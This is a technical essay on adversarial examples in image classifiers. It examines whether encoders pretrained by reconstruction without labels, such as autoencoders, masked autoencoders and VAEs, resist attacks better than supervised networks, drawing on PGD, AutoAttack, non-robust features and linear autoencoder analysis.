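# Pretraining by reconstruction, without labels, and its effect on adversarial vulnerability

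## Adversarial examples and encoders trained without labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image recognition, the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs of quite different things by about 0.0065 on average, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled them as ostriches.

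AlexNet learned from labelled photographs, and the labels shaped every layer. Engineers can also build a classifier in two steps. They first train an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a vector of numbers called features, on pictures without labels, for instance by having a second network reconstruct each picture from its features. They then attach a head, a small classifier that turns features into a class, and train the head with labels. The hypothesis is that a classifier whose encoder was trained by reconstruction has fewer class-specific weaknesses for an attacker to exploit than one trained with labels throughout. Part of its appeal comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which traces adversarial vulnerability to non-robust features, input patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. A loss without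 labels does not directly reward picking out such patterns.

### Budgets and robust accuracy

Write $s_k(x)$ for the score that a classifier gives to class $k$ on image $x$. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. The image is a list of $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and its correct class is $y$. An adversarial perturbation is a vector $\delta$ with

$$\arg\max_k s_k(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n .$$

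The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the size of the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a chosen norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, $\epsilon$ limits the Euclidean length $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ of the perturbation $\delta$, so the attacker can concentrate most of the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly across many.

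Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested more than fifty published models at the usual perturbation budgets. The $\ell_\infty$ budgets were 0.3 on MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (32-by-32 colour images in ten classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet (photographs). The $\ell_2$ budgets were 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. The budgets in the two norms are not equivalent, since shifting each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ budget.

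Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget, and clean accuracy is the share it gets right without an attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give another common measure, the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the model gets wrong, which doesn't require a budget fixed in advance. They concede that norm-bounded perturbations match real-world threats poorly, but defend the convention because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too.

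### How the attacks work

A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute how the loss changes with each pixel. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and may only be able to send queries. In a transferred attack, a black-box attacker crafts a perturbation using a substitute network and then submits the perturbed image to the target. This can work because perturbations made for one network often fool others with different settings or different training images, as Szegedy and colleagues found.

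An attack transferred from another network is a weaker test than a white-box attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured the gap on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attack. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 50.0% under a seven-step white-box attack. When they computed the same attack on an independently trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%, and when they computed it on a copy with ordinary training, accuracy was 86.0%.

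The cheapest white-box attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the training loss $L$ with respect to the image and move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

They call this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and they attribute its success to the number of pixels. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average size $m$, the perturbation changes each pixel's contribution by only $\epsilon m$ on average, but all the changes have the same sign, so together they can move the score by $\epsilon m n$. In their test, a logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error of 1.6% without the perturbation and 99% with it at $\epsilon=0.25$.

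Random noise lacks that alignment. If each pixel moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, the contributions mostly cancel. For weights of equal size, the typical change is about $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, which on a 784-pixel MNIST image is 28 times smaller than the aligned change. Adversarial robustness therefore differs from robustness to noise, blur or occlusion, which are not optimised against the model. Szegedy and colleagues showed the difference on digits. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 made the images hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly, while optimised perturbations of about 0.06 caused all of them to be misclassified.

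Training on random noise also does little to protect a network from adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassified 89.4% of gradient-sign examples after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with random shifts of $\pm\epsilon$ on each pixel, and 17.9% after training on adversarial examples. An encoder that handles noisy or partly masked images well may therefore still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

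Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient-sign step. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step of size $\alpha$, and moves any result that has left the allowed region back to the nearest allowed point, an operation written $\Pi_\epsilon$:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbations computed against its current parameters $\theta$. This amounts to solving $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,y)]$. At large perturbation budgets $\epsilon$, networks trained on one-step perturbations instead of PGD's repeated steps overfitted to them and showed no robustness against PGD.

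### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack can miss an adversarial perturbation that exists, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack overstates it. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier report of 70% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.7. That cannot be right, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

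Gradient masking is a less obvious cause of such errors. The model's gradients are missing, tiny or noisy, so attacks that follow them miss adversarial examples that still exist. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that designers can mask gradients unintentionally. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on this effect; they broke six completely and one partially. They also list its symptoms: a one-step attack does better than an iterative one, a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, or the model keeps some accuracy however large the allowed perturbation.

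Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are variants of PGD that reduce their step size automatically when progress stalls, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. On 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

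One of those models had a clean accuracy of 93.52%, which fell to 89.48% against PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, 35.82% against Square Attack, and 0% against the full set of attacks. Square Attack uses random search, and random search beating a gradient attack is the kind of symptom that Athalye and colleagues describe. Croce and Hein trace such failures partly to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient rounds to zero once a network assigns a probability near 1 to the correct class. Multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any of its decisions. By contrast, the hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points against the full set, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

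### Encoders, heads and label-free losses

Let $f$ be the encoder and $h$ the head, so the classifier computes $h(f(x))$. A linear head gives class $k$ the score $s_k(x)=w_k\cdot f(x)+b_k$. Supervised training fits both parts together using the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class $y$. Label-free pretraining removes $y from the loss. The early way to do this was reconstruction, which *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) describes as a generic loss that preserves information about the input while imposing little other structure.

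A plain autoencoder pairs the encoder with a decoder $g$ and minimises the squared error between the image and its reconstruction:

$$L_{\mathrm{AE}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|x-g(f(x))\|_2^2 .$$

Designers usually make the feature vector smaller than the image or constrain it in some other way, since the network could otherwise simply copy its input. In a denoising autoencoder the encoder receives a corrupted copy $\tilde{x}$, for instance one with added Gaussian noise, while the target remains the clean original:

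$$L_{\mathrm{DAE}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\tilde{x}}\,\|x-g(f(\tilde{x}))\|_2^2 .$$

The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) produces a probability distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over feature vectors $z$ instead of a single vector, and the decoder defines a distribution $p(x\mid z)$ over images:

$$L_{\mathrm{VAE}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[-\log p(x\mid z)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big].$$

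The term with the logarithm is the reconstruction error. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here it keeps the features close to a fixed distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) works on image patches. Training hides a random set $M$ of them, commonly three quarters of the image, and passes only the visible patches $x_V$ to the encoder. The decoder predicts the missing pixels, and the loss counts the hidden patches alone:

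$$L_{\mathrm{MAE}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,M}\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\big\|x_i-g(f(x_V))_i\big\|_2^2 .$$

After pretraining the engineer discards the decoder, and the encoder receives whole images.

Contrastive learning also does without labels, but it reconstructs nothing. Training makes two altered views of each image, for instance two crops with different colours, and gives them similar features while keeping the features of different images apart. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) names MoCo and SimCLR as examples. With $u_i$ and $u_i'$ for the features of the two views of image $i$, a typical loss is

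$$L_{\mathrm{CL}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,u_i')/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,u_j')/\tau)},$$

where sim is a similarity score, $j$ runs over the images in the batch and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss discriminates. In form this is a classification loss in which every image is a class of its own. A contrastive encoder thus does learn to push inputs apart, even though no human label enters, and findings about contrastive encoders need not carry over to reconstruction.

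An encoder pretrained without labels is usually given a classification head, which is trained with labels. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only a linear head. Fine-tuning also trains the encoder with labels, often all its layers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) uses linear heads to compare encoders from masked, contrastive, diffusion-based and supervised training. A head on a frozen encoder can also be larger. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) includes a transformer classifier on top of a frozen tokenizer, a network that turns an image into a sequence of discrete codes. A frozen encoder is a cleaner test of the hypothesis because fine-tuning lets the labels reshape the features. Labels can still influence a white-box attack on a frozen encoder, though, because the attacker computes gradients through both the encoder and the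 label-trained head.

Some defences also use an autoencoder, including its decoder, to clean up images before they reach an ordinary classifier. *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings* (2020) reports that researchers regard this denoising as gradient masking. When such a filter has no usable gradient, Athalye and colleagues run the image through it as normal but treat it as the identity function when they compute the gradient. Even if a cleaning filter succeeded, that would not show that a head attached directly to the encoder's features is robust.

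### Stable encoders and stable classifiers

Whether an encoder is stable is a question about features alone: how far can a small change to the image move $f(x)$? Distance in feature space has no absolute scale. Dividing every feature by 1,000 shrinks every movement, and a head with weights 1,000 times larger undoes the division. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, therefore compare the movement with the distances between images. Their breakaway risk is

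$$\mathbb{P}_{x,x'}\big[d(f(\hat{x}),f(x'))<d(f(\hat{x}),f(x))\big],$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance between features and $\hat{x}$ is the perturbed version of $x$, within the budget, whose features lie furthest from $f(x)$. In words, it is the probability that the worst perturbation of one image carries its features closer to those of some other image than to its own. The measure needs no labels, and the danger it tracks is practical. An attacker who has only a public encoder can edit a picture of a cat until its features resemble those of a dog, and so fool a private head that the attacker has never had access to.

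Whether the finished classifier is stable depends on the head as well. With a linear head, a perturbation changes the lead of the correct class $y$ over a rival $j$ by

$$(w_y-w_j)\cdot\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big),$$

and the classifier errs once that change wipes out the lead. Features can move a long way without harm if they move in directions that the head ignores, while a slight movement is enough if the lead was thin. The encoder nevertheless limits what any head can achieve. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, prove a lower bound on the adversarial risk, the error under attack, of every classifier built on a given encoder. The bound depends on how much the mutual information between inputs and features, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, can change under the worst perturbation.

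A fair test of whether the label-free encoder, or the classifier built on it, is more stable than its supervised counterpart holds the architecture, data, attack and budget fixed and compares models with equal clean accuracy. Clean accuracy matters because an encoder that maps every image to the same point is perfectly stable but useless. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained very small networks against PGD and the networks ended up predicting one fixed class. With ten equally common classes, such a network scores 10% with or without an attack, so it would rank first if robustness were measured by the accuracy lost.

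A comparison can also fail because both classifiers have near-zero accuracy at the usual budget. The accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under the one-step attack alone, at a budget of 0.3. Any difference between two such classifiers will show only at smaller budgets or in the minimum distance to an error. Szegedy and colleagues reported a minimum distance of this kind in 2013 for a set of networks that included a classifier on top of a frozen autoencoder.

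## The argument that training without labels leaves less to attack

The size of the perturbation an attacker needs depends on how far the correct class's score is ahead of a rival's and how quickly changes to the image can shrink that lead. The case for label-free encoders is mainly about how quickly the lead can shrink.

### Class-specific sensitivity

Take an encoder $f$ with a linear head, an image $x$ of class $y$, and a rival class $k$. The score gap between the classes is

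$$m(x)=(w_y-w_k)\cdot f(x)+b_y-b_k ,$$

and the classifier prefers $y$ to $k$ as long as the gap is positive. Let $J$ be the encoder's Jacobian at $x$, the matrix of partial derivatives that turns a tiny change in the pixels into the resulting change in the features. By the chain rule, the gradient of the gap is $J^\top(w_y-w_k)$, so for a small perturbation

$$m(x+\delta)\approx m(x)+\big(J^\top(w_y-w_k)\big)\cdot\delta .$$

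A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ does most damage when it points directly against this gradient, and it then reduces the gap by $\epsilon\,\|J^\top(w_y-w_k)\|_2$. The gap therefore closes at a distance of about

$$d_k(x)\approx\frac{m(x)}{\|J^\top(w_y-w_k)\|_2}.$$

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives the same formula geometrically, by approximating the curved boundary between two classes with a tangent plane and measuring the distance to that plane. Class-specific sensitivity is the reciprocal of that distance, $\|J^\top(w_y-w_k)\|_2/m(x)$, and the rival class with the highest value is the attacker's easiest target. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change this sensitivity, because the gap and its gradient scale by the same factor.

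For a budget in another norm $\ell_p$, *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) divides the gap by the $\ell_q$ norm of the gradient, where $q=p/(p-1)$. An $\ell_\infty$ budget therefore uses the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Many small weights add up through this same sum under the fast gradient sign method.

The formula treats the gap as a linear function of the image, which is accurate only near $x$. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) compares such estimates with the closest boundary points found by direct search. The estimates were much too small except for images within about 0.01 of the boundary. A guaranteed minimum distance requires a bound on the size of the gradient throughout a region around $x$, called a local Lipschitz constant. If $L_k$ is that bound for the gap between $y$ and $k$, a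 perturbation that stays within the region and is shorter than $m(x)/L_k$ cannot put $k$ ahead. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) introduced guarantees for individual images in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) gives the bound in this form, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still bases certification on the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant. The first-order formula offers no guarantee, but it separates the contributions of the encoder, the head and the size of the lead.

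### Overall sensitivity and class information

An encoder's overall sensitivity is the size of $J$, the most its features can change per unit of change in the image. Class information is how accurately the best possible head could predict the label from the features. Either can be high while class-specific sensitivity is low.

Suppose an image has three pixels, measured from mid-grey. The first, $x_1$, is 0.4 in class A and −0.4 in class B. The second, $x_2$, varies between −0.4 and 0.4 regardless of class. The third, $x_3$, is 0.004 in class A and −0.004 in class B. Each encoder below has a head that puts weights of 1 and −1 on the informative feature and ignores any other.

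| Encoder output | Overall sensitivity | Class information | Distance to boundary | Class-specific sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1,\,100x_2)$ | 100 | complete | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | complete | 0.004 | 250 |
| $100x_2$ | 100 | none | no useful boundary | not meaningful |

The encoder that outputs $(x_1, 100x_2)$ is a hundred times more sensitive overall than the one that outputs $x_3$, but its classifier withstands perturbations a hundred times larger. Each encoder's output fully determines the class.

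The size of $J$ also depends on the scale of the features, which is arbitrary. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) points out that rescaling the layers of a common type of network doesn't change its classifications. The size of $J$ still limits the damage, since $\|J^\top(w_y-w_k)\|$ cannot exceed $\|J\|\,\|w_y-w_k\|$. It also matters to the attacker Petrov and Kwiatkowska describe, who has only the encoder and doesn't know which features the head ignores.

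### Five premises

The argument for label-free encoders runs as follows:

1. Attacks exploit input directions that predict the class and are easy to change.
2. Supervised training amplifies every such direction, because each one helps to reduce the loss.
3. Reconstruction training does not select for these directions.
4. The labelled head cannot restore what the encoder has left out or weakened.
5. An attacker therefore needs a larger perturbation to fool the finished classifier.

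The argument predicts a smaller $\|J^\top(w_y-w_k)\|$ for an encoder trained by reconstruction, and it assumes that the score gap $m(x)$ does not shrink by as much.

Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues (2019) report in *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training* that pretraining with an autoencoder made radio-signal classifiers more resistant to attack. They expect the autoencoder to filter out non-salient features by projecting the signal into fewer dimensions, possibly with some loss of accuracy. Their explanation relies on compression rather than the absence of labels, so it would apply equally to a supervised network with a narrow layer. If the class-based argument is right, removing the labels should help even when the width of the network stays the same.

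*Defending Adversarial Examples via DNN Bottleneck Reinforcement* (2020) comes closer to the class-based argument. It divides a representation into structural information, such as edges and corners, and class-specific information, such as the appearance shared within a class. The proposed defence strengthens the structural part by training an autoencoder whose encoder is also the first part of the classifier. But it trains the autoencoder and classifier together, so labels still shape the encoder.

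### Non-robust features

The best support for the premises about attacks and supervised training comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $\phi$ from images to real numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\phi(x)\,]\ge\rho,\qquad \rho>0 .$$

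It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma,\qquad \gamma>0 .$$

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge0$. In the three-pixel example, $x_1/0.4$ and $x_3/0.004$ both have a correlation of 1 with the label. If the attacker can change each pixel by 0.01, the correlation falls only to 0.975 for $x_1/0.4$ but to −1.5 for $x_3/0.004$, so the third pixel now indicates the wrong class.

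An ordinary classification loss has no term that separates these cases. In the simplest version that Ilyas and colleagues consider, the loss is the negative average of $y$ times a weighted sum of features, so a feature matters only through its correlation with the label. They conclude that a classifier will use any useful feature available.

Their analysis of two Gaussian classes, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, makes the amplification explicit. The maximum-likelihood classifier takes the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the pixels are independent, each pixel's weight is its mean divided by its variance. If the three-pixel example has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on $x_1$ and 0.001 on $x_3$, their weights are 10 and 4,000. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is 97.7% accurate, and a typical image is 0.4 from its boundary. Adding $x_3$ raises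 the accuracy above 99.99% but cuts the distance to 0.005.

Adversarial training changes these weights. For small budgets, Ilyas and colleagues show that it replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. With $1/\lambda=0.001$, the weight on $x_3$ drops from 4,000 to about 4, while the weight on $x_1$ drops only from 10 to 9.5.

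To show that real images contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on images that looked mislabelled. For each training image, they chose a target class and used PGD to alter the image slightly until an ordinary classifier favoured the target. The $\ell_2$ budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as dogs and birds. They labelled each altered image with its target class, trained a new classifier on these images, and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

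With randomly chosen targets, the new classifier reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% for ordinary training. A commentary cited by Ilyas and colleagues found that the random version leaks a little information through robust features. A stricter version shifted every class to the next one, so that in Restricted ImageNet, for instance, every image labelled as a cat still looked like a dog. A classifier that relied on visible content would learn to call dogs cats and fail on the real test set. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet.

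A control on CIFAR-10 suggests that this accuracy came from the perturbations. When Ilyas and colleagues computed them using an adversarially trained classifier, which responds less to fragile patterns, accuracy fell to 25.2% for random targets and 5.8% for shifted ones. The classifier trained on this new shifted set had learned the visible content instead, since it scored 65.5% when they shifted the test labels in the same way. Architectures that learned more from the original shifted set were also more vulnerable to attacks transferred from the classifier used to produce it, as one would expect if different networks learn similar fragile features.

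These experiments establish premise 1 for many attacks, but not all. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability can have other causes. They cite adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that do not exploit non-robust features and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. An encoder without any non-robust features could still be vulnerable to such attacks.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept the labels and the ordinary loss but changed the images. For each CIFAR-10 image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until a chosen network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. The rebuilt images keep the features that network uses, while their other features are roughly uncorrelated with the label. The researchers then trained new classifiers on the rebuilt images and tested them on the original test set.

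| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network | ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt from an adversarially trained network | ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Original | adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

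Robust accuracy at the smaller budget stayed near 48% under attacks of up to 2,500 steps, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. Training with labels and cross-entropy therefore makes a classifier fragile only if the images also contain fragile features that predict the label. The hope for label-free pretraining is that the encoder will similarly filter out most fragile features before they reach the head. In this experiment, though, the useful filter came from a network already trained against attacks. The same procedure with an ordinary network gave no protection, and none of these networks was a reconstruction encoder.

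### Class content that supervised networks ignore

According to premise 2, supervised training amplifies *every* fragile, predictive direction. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) shows that supervised networks also ignore much of what distinguishes the classes. Cross-entropy rewards a network for predicting the label, so once a few features predict it well, the network gains little from using the rest.

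They built an invertible classifier, a network that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers from which the image can be recovered exactly. The first few numbers serve as class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The results looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first. This worked on MNIST and on ImageNet, where all 1,000 scores stayed the same. Using a gradient-based version of the method, they found the same failure in a standard ImageNet network, so invertibility was not the cause.

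A second classifier, trained on MNIST using only the ignored numbers, had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% of the original class scores. The ignored numbers therefore contained nearly complete class information, even though changing them did not affect the class scores.

These failures differ from the ones that robust accuracy measures. Jacobsen and colleagues change an image's true class without changing the network's prediction, and they set no limit on the size of the change. Robust accuracy is measured with attacks that make small changes to alter the prediction while keeping the true class the same, so a network can do well on one test and badly on the other.

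Taken literally, then, premise 2 is false, which could count against the hypothesis. If supervised networks use only a few of the available features, they may have fewer fragile directions than assumed, while an encoder that preserves more of the image could pass to the head fragile features that a supervised encoder would have dropped.

But an attacker needs only one fragile direction with a large weight. In another of Jacobsen and colleagues' experiments, each training digit had an extra pixel whose position revealed the class. A standard network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of the test images, which lacked the pixel. When background texture revealed the class instead, and the test images paired digits and textures at random, the error was 87.83%. The networks had relied on the added cue rather than the digit's shape, although the shape was just as informative.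 An encoder that preserved the shape would at least make it available to the head.

The finding therefore narrows premise 2 more than it refutes it. Supervised training amplifies some features that predict the label well, whether or not they are robust. This is enough to support the argument about the supervised encoder. But engineers usually train the head with cross-entropy too. If the encoder passes on both the telltale pixel and the shape, the head may rely on the pixel just as the supervised network did.

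### From the features to the finished classifier

Premise 3 is plausible for the loss, since reconstruction error involves no labels. In *Semantic Autoencoder and Its Potential Usage for Adversarial Attack* (2022), adding class information to an autoencoder's training made the features of each class cluster more tightly but barely changed reconstruction quality. Reconstruction error is therefore a weak indicator of how the features separate the classes.

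Even if training without labels does not select for fragile directions, an encoder may keep them because they help to recover the pixels or because it has spare capacity. Linear autoencoders allow an exact test, since the directions they keep can be derived algebraically. Repeating the relabelling experiment with encoders trained in other ways tests whether fragile features are useful in general or mainly to supervised networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) observes that the theory developed mainly around supervised learning, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* disputes that it applies to other training objectives.

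Whether the head can restore fragile directions depends on how much the encoder removes. Suppose that the encoder multiplies the image by an invertible matrix, $f(x)=Ax$. For the two Gaussian classes, the maximum-likelihood head now has weights proportional to $A^{-\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and its score is

$$(Ax)\cdot\big(A^{-\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\big)=x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu .$$

This is the same score, with the same sensitivity, as that of the classifier trained directly on pixels, whether the matrix $A$ came from labelled or unlabelled images. If the encoder shrinks $x_3$ a thousandfold, the head compensates with a weight a thousand times larger. Premise 4 therefore holds only if the encoder discards fragile directions, or shrinks them so far that a head with limited weights or limited training cannot recover them. Comparing heads on frozen encoders with fully fine-tuned networks shows how much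 the labelled stage restores those directions.

Premise 5 depends on the score gap as well as its gradient. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) argues that training without labels can shrink the gap. Because a contrastive encoder also separates images of the same class, each class spreads out and the space between classes narrows. Supervised contrastive training uses labels to pull images of the same class together, which leaves wider margins. A reconstruction encoder does not push images apart, but its training does not reward grouping them by class either. The semantic autoencoder's tighter groups came from its labels. If removing the labels halves both the gradient and the gap, the attacker still needs a perturbation of the same size.

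Attacks on finished classifiers test premise 5 directly, whether the classifiers are built on small autoencoders, masked autoencoders or contrastive encoders. These attacks alone cannot show which of the earlier premises hold. Adversarial pretraining without labels helps to separate the causes, because if an encoder becomes robust only when its pretraining includes attacks, then leaving out the labels was not enough to make it robust.

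## What a reconstruction objective makes an encoder keep

Premise 3 is that reconstruction training does not select for input directions that predict the class and are easy to change. We can check this exactly for a linear autoencoder, because its error depends only on how much the data vary in each direction.

### Linear autoencoders keep variance

Take examples $x$ with mean zero and covariance matrix $C$. A linear autoencoder with one unit reduces each example to a single number $w\cdot x$ and reconstructs it as $(w\cdot x)\,w$, where $w$ has length 1. Its expected error is

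$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-(w\cdot x)w\|_2^2=\mathrm{tr}\,C-w^\top C w .$$

The total variance $\mathrm{tr}\,C$ doesn't depend on $w$, so training can reduce the error only by raising $w^\top Cw$, the variance along $w$. The best $w$ is the direction of greatest variance, called the first principal component. With $K$ units, the autoencoder keeps the $K$ leading components. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) derive the solution for a single linear encoder trained on a weighted sum of a label-prediction loss and a reconstruction loss. As the weight on reconstruction grows, the solution moves from ordinary least-squares prediction of the labels to principal components.

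The labels play no part in $C$, but the classes do. If two equally common classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same noise covariance $\Sigma$, then $C=\Sigma+\mu\mu^\top$. The autoencoder and the best supervised linear rule therefore maximise different combinations of the same two terms:

$$\text{autoencoder: } (w\cdot\mu)^2+w^\top\Sigma w,\qquad \text{supervised rule: } \frac{(w\cdot\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

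A large difference between the classes raises both quantities, while noise raises the autoencoder's and lowers the supervised rule's. Neither formula includes the attacker's budget, so whether the autoencoder ends up with the more robust direction depends on the data.

### A favourable case and an unfavourable one

Suppose each example has a label $y=\pm1$ and 101 measurements. One strong measurement equals $2y$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. Each of the 100 weak measurements equals $0.1y$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the attacker can change every measurement by $\epsilon$, a linear rule that predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$ has an accuracy of

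$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\epsilon\|w\|_1}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

The best supervised rule weights each measurement by its mean divided by its noise variance, which gives 0.5 for the strong measurement and 0.4 for each weak one. The average score for the correct class is $0.5\times2+100\times0.4\times0.1=5$, and its variance is also 5, so clean accuracy is $\Phi(\sqrt5)$, or 98.7%. The weak measurements contribute four fifths of the average score. An attacker who can change each measurement by up to 0.1 can lower that average by $0.1\times(0.5+40)=4.05$, to 0.95, which reduces accuracy to 66%.

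The variance is 8 along the strong measurement (4 from the class and 4 from noise) and only 1.25 along the average of the weak ones, so the autoencoder's single unit gives the strong measurement a weight of 0.96 and each weak one 0.026. A threshold on the unit's output is 87% accurate on clean examples and 83% accurate under attack. No linear rule does noticeably better at this budget, since the attacker can erase the class signal in every weak measurement and the strong one alone gives 83%. However, the autoencoder's clean accuracy is nearly 12 points lower than the supervised rule's, and the supervised rule is more accurate at any budget below about 0.07.

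In the unfavourable case, 100 new measurements replace these, each equal to $0.3y$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The variance along their average is $1+100\times0.09=10$, and it is 1 in every perpendicular direction, so the autoencoder keeps the average. The supervised rule also weights all the measurements equally, so the two rules are identical. The sum of the measurements has a mean of $30y$ and a standard deviation of 10, which gives 99.9% clean accuracy. An attack with a budget of 0.3 removes the whole mean and reduces accuracy to chance, 50%.

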